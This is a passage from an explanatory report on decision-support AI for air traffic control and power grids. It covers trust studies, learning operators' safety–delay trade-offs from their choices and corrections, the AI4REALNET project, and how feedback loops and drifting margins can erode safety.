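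Hurter and colleagues recommend using explanations in training, debriefing and planning, and leaving them out of decisions under severe time pressure. The participants' comments support this, but the reported results include only ratings, interviews and brain measurements. Without an assessment of the solutions participants drew, it is unclear whether any display led to better ones.

### Safe agents that fell below professional standards

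A controller may also understand a system's behaviour and reject it for good reason. This happened in Project Bluebird, which the British air traffic control company NATS runs with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. Controllers had found one of the project's two agents, Hawk, overly cautious. Hawk follows rules based on expert interviews, while the other agent, Falcon, searches for efficient flight plans.

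In preliminary findings from Procter and colleagues, controllers who thought aloud while watching both agents found Hawk easier to interpret. They valued seeing Falcon's plans for all the relevant aircraft, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret". The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling, and trusted them less after seeing the same weakness again. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may not trust an agent whose behaviour is transparent and safe if it falls below their standards. They don't say how many controllers took part.

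Safety and professional standards may sound like the same thing in this job. The difference becomes clearer in Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, who had college instructors grade the agents on the simulator exams that NATS trainees take. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises, and an assessor decided the final grades:

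| Area | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Falcon failed on safety without any loss of separation. In one of Hawk's assessments, the aircraft also stayed far enough apart throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to "ensure" separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. For example, they may let an aircraft climb only to a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, so that a slow pilot or a change in the wind can't bring the two together.

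A resolution can therefore look good in a simulation and still be bad practice. If B needs a second turn at a precise moment, its estimated risk may be as low as 3 in 10,000 only because the software assumes that the controller and pilot will act on time. A controller who rejects B for this reason isn't necessarily undervaluing good advice.

The exam also shows how researchers could judge advice without agreeing on exactly how much weight to give safety. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 exercises by agents and human trainees. Their scores were fairly consistent (an agreement statistic of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), and no less consistent for agents than for trainees. If the agents that controllers distrusted had the same faults as those that failed the exam, the distrust was appropriate. But the two studies may have used different versions of Hawk, and neither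 tested whether controllers would accept its good instructions and reject its bad ones.

### Trust in a system that makes the same choice

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) examined agreement and explanation in emergency triage, where medical staff decide whom to treat first. The 263 participants had no medical training. Each chose between casualties, then saw an AI make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case and rated their trust in it. One group always saw explanations, another could open them with a button, and a third got none.

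Among people who could open an explanation, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant (p = 0.02). Trust tended to be lower without explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.10).

The paper's published figures don't support its abstract's claim that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI. The effect did not differ significantly between people who agreed and people who disagreed, and the estimated effect was larger for those who disagreed. Having no explanation, compared with having one behind a button, multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.64 for people who disagreed and by about 0.90 for people who agreed.

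The main result shows why trust ratings are a poor measure of appropriate reliance. The researchers chose dilemmas without a right answer, so an AI that agreed with the participant was no more accurate than one that disagreed. The AI that agreed may have shared the participant's values, which is a sensible reason to trust it with such a choice. But if people also trust a system more when it shares their factual mistakes, agreement will make those mistakes harder to catch.

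### Learning how decisions turn out

The largest body of evidence on decision quality comes from outside air traffic control. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. The tasks included classifying images, predicting whether offenders would commit new crimes and translating computer code. Berger and colleagues asked whether people working with AI outperformed the better of the two alone, and whether the result depended on participants learning the correct answer after each case or group of cases.

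The results below are in standard deviations. A positive number means that the person and the AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone:

| Conditions | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations and outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations only | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Outcome feedback only | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.28 |
| Neither | −0.14 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

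When people received explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both explanations and feedback, the combination probably did better, although the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help only when people can learn to check how reliable the AI is. For example, someone who sees the AI's reasons and the results might discover that it is usually wrong when it relies on a particular clue.

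Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback, and none of them randomly assigned who received it. The studies with feedback may therefore have had better results for other reasons, such as easier tasks. However, the overall pattern stayed the same after adjusting for several study characteristics, one at a time. All the experiments took place in artificial settings, and participants typically handled about 30 cases in a single session.

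Air traffic controllers would also learn very little about risk from outcomes. A controller who accepts resolutions like B 1,000 times has a 74% chance of never seeing a loss of separation. With resolutions like C, which carry a third of the risk, the chance is 90%. Most controllers would see no loss of separation either way, but they would see B save 90 seconds every time. They could therefore conclude from experience alone that B is just as safe as C.

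Designers could show controllers how far apart aircraft were predicted to pass and how far apart they actually passed, which is more informative than whether separation was lost. If the system predicted 7 miles and the aircraft passed 6.2 miles apart, the controller could learn from that error the same day. After a few hundred conflicts, the controller might notice that the predictions are worst for slow-turning aircraft or in strong winds. Simulators can also show what would have happened under the rejected resolution, which controllers can't observe in real traffic.

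### Which studies measured decision quality

Most of the research with controllers measured what they thought of the advice or how they responded to it:

| Source | Participants | What the researchers measured | Quality of people's decisions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westin and colleagues (MAHALO) | 32 controllers analysed | Acceptance, changes to the advice, response time, ratings | No |
| Hurter and colleagues (ARTIMATION) | 11 professionals, 10 students | Ratings, comments, brain activity | No |
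| Procter and colleagues (Bluebird) | Controllers, number not given | Comments | No |
| Carvell and colleagues (Bluebird) | Instructors grading agents | Quality of the agents' own control | No |
| Smith and colleagues | 263 lay people | Trust ratings | No |
| Berger and colleagues | 74 earlier studies | Task performance | Yes, but only in artificial settings |

The experiment with 32 pilots came closer to measuring appropriate reliance than the other studies of professionals, because it counted how many pilots accepted a recommended airport without considering traffic that the software had left out. Only one of its three scenarios tested this.

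A more direct test would combine parts of these studies. Controllers in a simulator would receive advice that is mostly sound but sometimes contains a planted error, such as a risk estimate that ignores a slow turn. Some would see only the recommendation, and others would also see how its safety and efficiency compare with those of the nearest alternatives. Instructors who didn't know which version a controller had used would grade the results. If explanations improve reliance, controllers who see them should reject more of the faulty advice without rejecting more of the sound advice.

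The errors would have to be rare, because controllers who find a mistake in every third recommendation will soon check everything. With one error in 50 conflicts, however, a controller who handles 100 conflicts would see only two errors, so researchers would need long sessions or many controllers to learn much about how well controllers catch them. In MAHALO, each controller took part for about three hours at a time, and each of the 18 main runs contained one conflict.

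## Learning an operator's priorities from choices, corrections and comments

Operators who accept, reject or change a recommendation give the system information about what they want. The system can use this information to revise the current plan or to bring later recommendations closer to the operator's priorities. In both cases, the system has to interpret a response that can have several explanations.

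### Six kinds of feedback

Suppose the system recommends B for the two aircraft, using a weight of 100,000 seconds per loss of separation. The controller could respond in any of these ways:

| Feedback | Example | What the system can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance | The controller accepts B | Their weight is between about 23,500 and 450,000, if they considered A and C at all |
| Override | The controller chooses C | They prefer C in this case, for an unknown reason |
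| Small adjustment | The controller turns the aircraft slightly further than B does | B is roughly right, but they want a little more distance |
| New constraint | "Keep the first aircraft north of the storm" | Some routes are unacceptable today |
| Stated weight | "Preventing a loss of separation is worth 500,000 seconds of delay" | The trade-off they say they want |
| Comment on the explanation | "B is riskier than that, because this aircraft turns slowly" | Which part of the calculation they think is wrong |

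A small adjustment can be more informative than an override. Suppose turning slightly further adds 10 seconds to B and cuts its risk from 3 to 2.5 in 10,000. A controller who makes that change to reduce the risk has a weight of at least 200,000. If another 10 seconds would cut the risk only to 2.3 in 10,000, and the controller doesn't turn that far, their weight is at most 500,000. This range is much narrower than the one for acceptance, but it is valid only if the controller knew the figures.

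Few controllers think in seconds of delay per loss of separation, so the weight they state may not match what they do, even though it looks like the most direct feedback. Designers can check the weight against a few choices. For example, a controller who states 500,000 should prefer C to B.

### Changing one plan or changing the model

Feedback can change only the current plan or the model behind every later recommendation. A new constraint usually applies to one plan. In *Human Control of Air Traffic Trajectory Optimizer*, Turnbull and Richards let a controller specify which of two aircraft should go first or pass above the other, and an optimiser then resolves the conflict within those limits.

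In *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids*, Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues (2026) list 14 constraints on switching plans for power grids and find that an optimiser can directly handle only four. The others include staff availability, wear on equipment and the work of checking an unfamiliar layout. Their prototype therefore lets an operator edit the plan and run the optimiser again. For each hour, the operator can fix the grid's layout, restrict the optimiser to certain layouts or let it choose freely. The software reuses most of its earlier calculations, which makes repeated runs faster.

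Gardner and colleagues tried this on 12 hours of a simulated 120-node grid that resembles the German grid expected in 2037. The first plan contained 76 switching actions, more than they thought operators would accept. From the sixth hour on, it alternated between two layouts. Keeping either layout fixed for those hours made the optimiser's overall objective at most 0.5% worse, so the alternation achieved very little.

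After further edits, the plan needed only 10 switching actions, a reduction of 86.8%, and its objective was 0.2% worse than the first plan's. The objective is mostly cost, but its penalty for cutting renewable output is higher than the actual cost of doing so. One of the final layouts was a new one that Gardner and colleagues had created by changing a single substation, so the optimiser could not have found this plan on its own.

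They call the process "exemplary" and mention no control-room operator, so they presumably made the edits themselves. The case suggests that a knowledgeable person can make a plan much simpler at little cost. It doesn't show that operators could do this during a shift, or that plans for other days could be simplified as easily.

These edits wouldn't improve the next day's plan, which might again start with dozens of switching actions. To learn from them, the software would need a weight for switching. Accepting a 0.2% worse objective to avoid 66 actions implies that avoiding each one is worth, on average, at least 0.003% of the objective. With that weight, the optimiser might propose a simpler plan from the start. But if the operator wanted less switching only because half the maintenance staff were ill, the weight would be wrong as soon as they recovered. The software should therefore update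 its model from an edit only if the reason for the edit will still apply next time.

### How choices narrow down a weight

Preference learning estimates what people value from the options they choose. The simplest version assumes that they always pick the option with the best score according to their own weight. A controller who chooses B over A, for example, must have a weight of at least about 23,500, the point where the two tie. Further choices narrow the range. In the earlier conflict between E (30 seconds, 5 in 10,000) and F (90 seconds, 1 in 10,000), a controller who picks F must have a weight of at least 150,000:

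| Choice | What it implies | Range that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B over A | At least 23,500 | 23,500 and above |
| B over C | At most 450,000 | 23,500 to 450,000 |
| F over E | At least 150,000 | 150,000 to 450,000 |

With a third objective, such as the number of turns, the software has to find two weights instead of one. If every possible pair of weights is a point on a map, each choice the operator makes rules out all the points on one side of a straight line. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes the general case, in which the weights that fit a person's behaviour form a region with flat sides.

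Software can narrow this range faster by choosing its questions carefully. For example, it could ask the controller to choose between one resolution with a delay of 40 seconds and a risk of 3 in 10,000, and another with a delay of 100 seconds and a risk of 1 in 10,000. These tie at a weight of 300,000, so either answer removes half of the remaining range. Five questions that each halve the range would reduce its width from 300,000 to less than 10,000, whereas repeating the choice between A and B would add no information.

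Choices alone never identify one exact weight. Brown and colleagues point out that infinitely many reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour. One of them values every outcome at zero, which makes any behaviour optimal. Learning software needs a way to exclude such useless functions.

### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose the controller faces ten similar conflicts and chooses B over C in nine of them. Under the strict rule, choosing B implies a weight of at most 450,000, and choosing C implies a weight of at least 450,000. Only a weight of exactly 450,000 fits all ten choices, but it is much more likely that the controller made one mistake.

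Most preference learning therefore treats choices as probabilistic. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model. For scores where lower is better, it becomes:

> *P*(C over B) = 1 / (1 + exp((score of C − score of B) / *β*))

The number *β* sets how often people make mistakes. When it is close to zero, they almost always choose the option with the better score. When it is very large, they choose almost at random. With *β* set to 30 seconds, the formula gives these probabilities:

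| Controller's weight | Score of B | Score of C | Chance of choosing C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 90 | 160 | 9% |
| 400,000 | 180 | 190 | 42% |
| 500,000 | 210 | 200 | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 360 | 250 | 98% |

The software can now compare how strongly the evidence supports different weights instead of ruling them out. A single choice of C is 6.6 times as likely from a controller with a weight of 500,000 as from one with a weight of 100,000. But if the controller who chose C then chooses B in nine similar conflicts, the ten choices together are about 170 times as likely with a weight of 100,000 as with 500,000.

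The formula models mistakes as random and occurring mostly in close calls. It therefore can't account for storms missing from the software's data, because a controller who avoids B in every storm isn't making random mistakes.

### Three reasons for choosing C

A controller who overrides B and chooses C could have any of the three reasons described earlier, and each calls for a different change to the system. The table assumes that the system offers only B and C. If D were available, a controller who merely thought B was riskier than estimated might choose D instead.

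| Reason for choosing C | What has to be true | What the system should change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The controller values safety more | Their weight is above 450,000 | The weight |
| The controller thinks B is riskier | They put B's risk above 1 in 1,000 | The risk estimate, if they are right |
| The controller knows something the model lacks | It counts against B by more than 70 seconds | This plan, or the model's inputs |

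The second and third rows assume that the controller shares the system's weight of 100,000. A choice can also have more than one reason. A controller would still choose B with a weight of 300,000 and the system's estimates, or with a weight of 100,000 and an estimate of 6 in 10,000 for B's risk. But a controller with both the higher weight and the higher risk estimate would score B at 240 and C at 180, and so would choose C. Software that adjusts only the weight or only the risk to explain this choice would overcorrect, raising the weight above 450,000 or the risk above 1 in 1,000.

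The underlying difficulty is that people's choices depend on both what they value and what they expect to work. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple constructed example, that software can learn severely misaligned goals if it confuses the two even slightly. For instance, controllers might favour early turns because these usually keep aircraft further apart. A system that learned to value early turns for their own sake would also turn aircraft that were never going to come close.

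### Separating the reasons with one question

A trade-off explanation can make the override much easier to interpret. Suppose the display shows this when the controller chooses C:

> C cuts the risk of losing separation from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 but adds 90 seconds of delay. At the current weight, that reduction is worth 20 seconds of delay.

The system then asks one question: "Is the problem the risk figures, the 20 seconds, or something not shown here?" The controller can pick more than one answer.

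- If the problem is the 20 seconds, the controller disagrees with the weight. Choosing C implies that they value the lower risk at 90 seconds or more, and they could give their own figure.
- If the problem is the risk figures, the weight should stay as it is. Engineers can check whether aircraft like this one really do pass closer than the software predicts.
- If something is missing, the controller can name it. A storm calls for a constraint on today's plan, and perhaps for weather data in the next version of the software.

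During a conflict, even one question may be too much for the controller. The system could record the situation and ask after the shift, but by then the controller may have forgotten the reason or may give a more respectable one, such as "I put safety first" instead of admitting to a habit. The system could check the answer against later choices. A controller whose weight really is above 450,000 should also prefer F to E, and should choose the safer option on clear days as well as stormy ones. This procedure follows from the arithmetic of the example, and someone would still have to test whether controllers answer such questions accurately.

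### Learning from flight tracks and past solutions

Software can also learn from what controllers have already done, without asking them anything. *Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) applies a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, to real flight tracks from an American data feed.

Flight tracks don't include the routes that controllers rejected, so a planner generates an alternative route between the start and end of each real flight, using its current estimate of the costs. The software then raises the cost of places that only the planned route passes through, and lowers the cost of places that only the real flight passes through. After many flights, this produces a map of costs around an airport, plus a penalty for flying close to other aircraft. People can read the cost map and compare it with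 the airport's published procedures.

Tolstaya and colleagues note that a single behaviour can be optimal under many different reward functions. They therefore assume that a route's probability rises exponentially with its reward, much as the Bradley–Terry model does for pairs of options. This lets the software choose among the possible reward functions, but it can't show why aircraft avoid a place, because high ground, a noise rule and a month of bad weather could all produce the same low reward on the map.

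Another approach is to copy controllers' solutions. In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues asked one controller to resolve 500 simulated conflicts by dragging a turning point on an aircraft's route. Each scenario contained five aircraft, two of which would lose separation within four to eight minutes. The group had presented this kind of solver at a 2019 conference, in *An intelligent interactive conflict solver incorporating air traffic controllers' preferences*.

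Tran and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent on 400 of the solutions and tested it on the other 100. The agent received a large penalty for any route that failed to keep the aircraft apart, and a smaller one that grew with the distance between its turning point and the controller's. In more than 65% of the test conflicts, the total penalty was below 100, which corresponds to turning points within about 10 nautical miles of each other. Tran and colleagues describe these suggestions as close to the controller's own, which seems generous because 10 nautical miles is twice the minimum separation and could mean a noticeably different route. They didn't ask the controller to judge the suggestions.

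Tran and colleagues say that their method is not inverse reinforcement learning. Their agent learns where the controller would turn, but not how the controller weighs delay against risk. In *Towards conformal automation in air traffic control*, Guleria, Pham and colleagues (2024) also learn controllers' strategies by copying them, using a technique called behaviour cloning. Copying can work well in familiar conflicts, but knowing how the controller weighs delay against risk is more useful in unfamiliar ones, because software can apply that weighting to options that nobody has chosen before.

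Copying people's decisions also requires them to be fairly consistent, and Tran and colleagues assume their controller was. *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks* (2019) found that models predicted controllers' decisions better when the controllers were more consistent, and that models trained on one person had an advantage over general ones. Inconsistency also limited MAHALO's personal models.

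### Readable models from comparisons of flights

Some priorities can't be expressed as a single weight. For example, pilots may care little about altitude until an aircraft gets dangerously low, and then care about almost nothing else. A neural network can learn such a pattern from people's choices, but what it has learned is hard to interpret.

Bewley and colleagues use a decision tree as a compromise. Their software learns which kinds of flying are better by comparing pairs of simulated fast-jet flights. It first estimates a score for each flight from the comparisons that flight won and lost. It then looks for simple rules, such as "altitude below 50", that separate good flying from bad, and scores each combination of rules higher if the better flights spent more time meeting it. Last, it removes rules that add little, leaving a tree with around 20 end points. An agent learns to fly by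 maximising the tree's score, and its flights provide new pairs to compare.

The jets had to follow another aircraft, chase an erratic one or approach a runway. No pilots took part. A formula for good flying supplied the 1,000 comparisons for each task, which let Bewley and colleagues measure how much performance each model lost through imperfect learning. On this scale, 0% means flying as well as an agent trained on the true formula, and 100% means flying no better than at random:

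| Task | Neural network | Decision tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow | 0% | 12% |
| Chase | −3% | 4% |
| Land | 1% | 5% |

These are medians over ten runs. The negative figure means the agent flew slightly better with the learned model than with the true formula, perhaps because the learned model gave more helpful guidance during training. Making the model readable reduced performance somewhat, especially in the simplest task. But the tree for the chase task had correctly learned the minimum safe altitude, and the agent dropped below it in only 8 of 500 flights. An expert who reads the tree could spot a wrong altitude limit before anyone uses the tree.

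Performance held up until about 20% of the comparisons were wrong, and didn't drop much with only a quarter of the data. Each flight lasts about 20 seconds, so cutting 1,000 comparisons to 250 would reduce the viewing time from about 11 hours to less than 3 for an expert who watched both flights every time. Real pilots might be harder to learn from than the formula because they can disagree with one another about what good flying is, whereas the simulated errors were mostly random or came from paying too much attention to the end of a flight.

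### Correcting the reasons as well as the answer

A system can recommend the right action for a bad reason. Suppose a learned model estimates B's risk, and its explanation shows that the estimate depends heavily on which airline operates the flight. The controller accepts B but thinks the airline shouldn't matter. If the system learns only from acceptance, it will treat this as support for the whole calculation, including its reliance on the airline.

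Explanatory interactive learning lets people correct a model's reasons as well as its decisions. The software shows a person some of the model's decisions with explanations, and the person marks what the model is using improperly. The software then updates the model to take account of those corrections, and the two steps repeat. For example, a medical model may classify X-rays accurately by relying on marks in the background. A doctor can mark that part of the image as irrelevant, even when the diagnosis is right.

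This works only if the explanation is faithful. If the airline doesn't actually affect the model's output, telling the model to ignore it won't fix the real fault.

People's corrections may also depend on what they saw earlier. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who first saw an AI do well relied on it too much, while those who first saw it make mistakes trusted it too little. If the same happened in debugging sessions, the order of the examples could change what the system learns. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested this on 713 people recruited online (*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, 2025, a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference).

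Participants saw blurred photographs in which a box supposedly showed where an AI had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. No AI was involved, so the researchers could control when mistakes appeared. In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 images, of which 60% had a correct box. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third.

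Order made very little difference. Participants' boxes covered an average of 75 to 76% of the face in every group, and the groups rated the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically. The clearest effect was on difficult images where the AI's box was wrong. On these, the boxes of people who had seen many mistakes early overlapped the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. Early mistakes apparently made people slightly less willing to accept later ones.

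The second experiment, with 354 people, had two sessions. In the first, the AI was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. Participants then heard that their feedback had updated the AI, and everyone saw the same second session. The AI's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how much participants agreed with it in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations after an update, which is a good reason to tell operators when a model has changed.

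The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, participants covered 88% of the face in easy images but only 62% in difficult ones. This is a problem for the method because the software usually requests input on cases where its predictions are uncertain, and people may find those cases hard too. Designers could give less weight to corrections of difficult cases or ask several people about each one.

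The results may not carry over to controllers, because a face has one true position, while how much an aircraft's speed should affect a risk estimate is often debatable. The experiments also ended once the feedback was collected, so they didn't test whether a model would improve after learning from it.

### Showing operators what the system has learned

Controllers who correct a system without seeing what it has inferred about their priorities can waste time on the wrong corrections. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) proposes that the system display its current understanding of the person's priorities, so that the person can see where it is wrong and choose corrections that address those errors. Sanneman and Shah later called this approach transparent value alignment.

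After the three choices in the preference-learning example, such a display could show: "Your choices suggest that you would accept between 42 and 125 hours of delay, summed over many flights, to prevent one loss of separation." A controller who thinks this range is far too low can object immediately, instead of overriding similar recommendations for weeks. The display could also list the choices used to make the estimate. If most of them came from one stormy afternoon, the controller could tell the system to ignore the choices from that afternoon.

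Sanneman and Shah describe two ways to explain a learned reward. The system can show the objectives and their weights, perhaps only the most important ones, or it can show examples of the behaviour that the weights produce. Showing the weights is more direct, but even people who understand every weight may struggle to predict what the system will do. They expect weights to work better in simple settings and examples of behaviour to work better in complex ones.

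The paper also suggests several ways to test whether people have understood the system's priorities. Participants could describe them in their own words, pick the relevant objectives from a list, predict which of several plans the system would choose, or produce the plan it would rank highest. The paper proposes an experiment along these lines but reports no results.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method that shows what an agent did, what it could have done from the same starting point, and the reward the learned model assigns to each. In the paper's illustration, a car earns 4 points for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the other lane, so a user can guess that the model penalises swerving.

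For the two aircraft, the display could show the tracks for B and C with the learned model's score for each. This might show faults that a list of weights would not show. If two routes have the same delay and risk but the one with a left turn always scores better, the system has probably learned a controller's habit as if it were a goal.

Wehner and colleagues tested their explanations on a neural network that stood in for a person. The network became better at predicting the rewards of new behaviour in a simulated rescue from a burning building, though its predictions were far from perfect. The test shows that the explanations contain useful information, but not whether people can extract it.

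Operators can also check what a system has learned by testing its choices. Brown and colleagues compare this to a driving test, which is shorter than driving lessons because the examiner only has to decide whether the candidate passes. Suppose a controller's weight is 100,000. If a system chooses B over A and E over F, its weight must be between 23,500 and 150,000. Without finding out the exact weight, the controller can tell that the system will make the same choices as the controller in both conflicts.

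Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially designed test environments can be enough to verify that a system agrees with the controller across an infinite family of situations. The proof assumes idealised conditions, including that the system always chooses the best action according to its own reward function. A system that sometimes errs, or that relies on an input the tests don't cover, could pass and still disagree with the controller later.

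### Co-learning in AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET, a European research project, is trying to bring this kind of learning into control rooms for power grids, railways and air traffic. It uses the term co-learning for arrangements in which operators and AI learn from each other. In the project's framework, Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that co-learning may require the AI to give specific advice that the operator can accept, reject or modify, instead of acting by itself. Operators also need support for their own learning, and *A methodical approach to AI-supported human learning in complex task environments* addresses how to design it.

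The project's latest periodic report, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, covers the year to September 2025. It lists inverse reinforcement learning, adjustable levels of autonomy and an agent that takes preferences into account. It also describes an interactive algorithm for dividing airspace into sectors, which is meant to give people more control over the result. The project publications listed by CORDIS include a 2024 paper on how observing suboptimal experts can reduce the ambiguity in interpreting people's choices.

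*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026), a February presentation, describes how the power grid tools fit together. The platform combines a simulated grid, learning agents, warnings when an agent is likely to fail, and a screen where operators can adopt the AI's suggestions. The partners planned to integrate the parts in April 2026 at RTE, the French grid operator. The presentation also shows a railway planner that adjusts its weights until its routes resemble those of an expert, in this case a slower algorithm that finds optimal routes. The planner therefore learns to be efficient but learns nothing about a dispatcher's priorities.

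Neither the report nor the presentation gives results on whether operators' feedback improved later advice. The project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, and its evaluation plans cover trust, workload and collaboration. Tools already in control rooms are further behind in learning from feedback. Koster (2025) observes in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* that systems such as TenneT's GridOptions still give information and advice in one direction only. AI4REALNET ends in March 2027, when the partners plan to publish the last of three software releases.

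## When a system should not adapt to its operators

A system that learns from its operators' choices will pick up their habits and mistakes along with their knowledge. It can also pick up the pressures they work under, which are hard to tell apart from their preferences.

### The case for adapting

Operators know things that designers don't, and they are accountable for the result. The sociologist Diane Vaughan did fieldwork at four American air traffic control facilities. In Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* (2022), she explains that controllers keep adjusting standard procedures to local conditions because every airspace is different. They learn, for example, to tell from a pilot's voice that he won't manage what they have just asked him to do. When Vaughan returned in 2017, controllers were working to restore what they had lost in a move to automated systems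 and a new building.

Rasmussen (1997) adds in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that people almost never follow rules to the letter, and that their departures often make sense given their workload and the time available. A system that never adapted would keep recommending the textbook answer even where experienced people have found a better one.

Operators' choices are a reason to adapt a system only if they express the operators' knowledge and the priorities behind them are the ones the system ought to have. Controllers often resolve the same conflict differently on different days, so part of what a system learns from them is noise. They also accept some advice simply because they are busy. Knowing that pilots in a certain area turn late helps a controller judge risk, but it doesn't settle how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a loss of separation.

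### How a system can learn from its own recommendations

Suppose the system recommends B for the two aircraft and shows C as the only alternative. The controllers would choose C every time they compared the two, but they usually accept B without looking. The system then learns as follows:

1. It recommends B.
2. Most controllers accept B out of habit.
3. The software records each acceptance as a choice of B over C.
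4. It estimates the weight that best explains these choices, which is lower than the controllers' own.
5. It uses this weight for its next recommendations, which controllers again accept out of habit.

The size of the error depends on how often controllers look. The Bradley–Terry formula, with *β* set to 30 seconds as before, gives these results:

| How often controllers compare B with C | Recorded choices of B | Weight the system infers | Best resolution at that weight |
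| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 time in 5 | 80% | 242,000 | B |
| 1 time in 10 | 90% | 120,000 | B |
| 1 time in 20 | 95% | 8,000 | A |

In the last row, the system will start to recommend A, although nobody ever chose it and it has 20 times the risk of C, which the controllers actually prefer. The formula treats near-unanimous acceptance of B as a strong preference for B over C, which only a very low weight on safety can explain. If the record also included choices between A and B, the acceptances of B would stop the weight from falling so far, but the controllers' preference for C would still be missing.

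The same problem affects software that recommends products or films. The review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) distinguishes between systems that retrain on feedback about items they selected themselves and a loop in which users change their preferences in response to the suggestions. A controller who sees B recommended for a year may come to regard its risk as normal. The learned weight would then match the controller's view, so comparing the two would not reveal the change. To detect it, the control centre would need a record of what controllers preferred before they started using the system.

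Designers can weaken the first loop by counting an acceptance only if the controller opened the comparison with C. Counting only overrides would create the opposite bias, because the record would leave out satisfied controllers. The simulator is a better source of data, because controllers can resolve conflicts there before they see any advice.

### Why six quiet months prove little

Experience might seem likely to expose a system that had become too risky, but losses of separation are too rare for that. Suppose a controller handles 100 conflicts like the example each month, or 600 in six months:

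| Risk per conflict | Chance of no loss of separation in six months |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 (C) | 94% |
| 3 in 10,000 (B) | 84% |
| 10 in 10,000 | 55% |
| 20 in 10,000 (A) | 30% |

Six months without a loss are only about 1.5 times as likely if the risk is 3 in 10,000 as if it is 10 in 10,000. Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 60%. To rule out a risk above 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the controller would need about 10,000 conflicts in a row without a loss, which would take more than eight years.

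A controller who switches from C to B saves 15 hours in six months and can expect only 0.12 additional losses of separation. If eight controllers switch, they will together cause about one extra loss on average, and most of them will see only the time saved.

A centre that pools the records of 50 such controllers would have 10,000 conflicts in two months. Pooling helps, but the calculation assumes the risk stays constant. If margins are shrinking, a good record from last year is weak evidence about this month.

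### How margins shrink

Rasmussen describes how such incentives are likely to cause "a systematic migration" towards the limit of safe performance. Most jobs leave people some freedom in how they do the work, and they keep trying small variations. Managers encourage the cheaper ones, and workers notice which take less effort. Several layers of protection can hide the migration, because skipping one safeguard has no visible effect while the others hold.

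Vaughan studied a similar process at NASA and called it the normalisation of deviance, in which departures from a standard gradually become accepted practice. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned that cold weather could affect the rubber seals in its boosters. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that Vaughan found records of NASA consistently following its decision procedures, when she had expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. Engineers kept fixing the seals, the shuttle kept returning, and the problem came to look like an acceptable risk.

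Learning software could reproduce this pattern. Suppose controllers normally leave 8 miles between aircraft, and each update reduces the recommended gap by 5%. The first update takes it to 7.6 miles, which few reviewers would object to. The tenth takes it to 4.8 miles, below the legal minimum of 5. A fixed limit at 5 miles would block the tenth update, but the first nine would already have removed nearly all of the buffer against gusts and late turns. Reviewers would notice the shrinking gap much sooner if they compared each update with the original version instead of the previous one.

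A smaller margin can be justified, since controllers may discover that a gap was needlessly wide. Rasmussen writes that working close to a known limit may be safer than requiring excessive margins, which tend to erode unpredictably under pressure. He recommends identifying the limits and making them visible to the people doing the work. But his account is too general to locate the limit in a particular sector, and after an accident almost any efficient practice can look like drift.

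### The collision near Reagan National Airport

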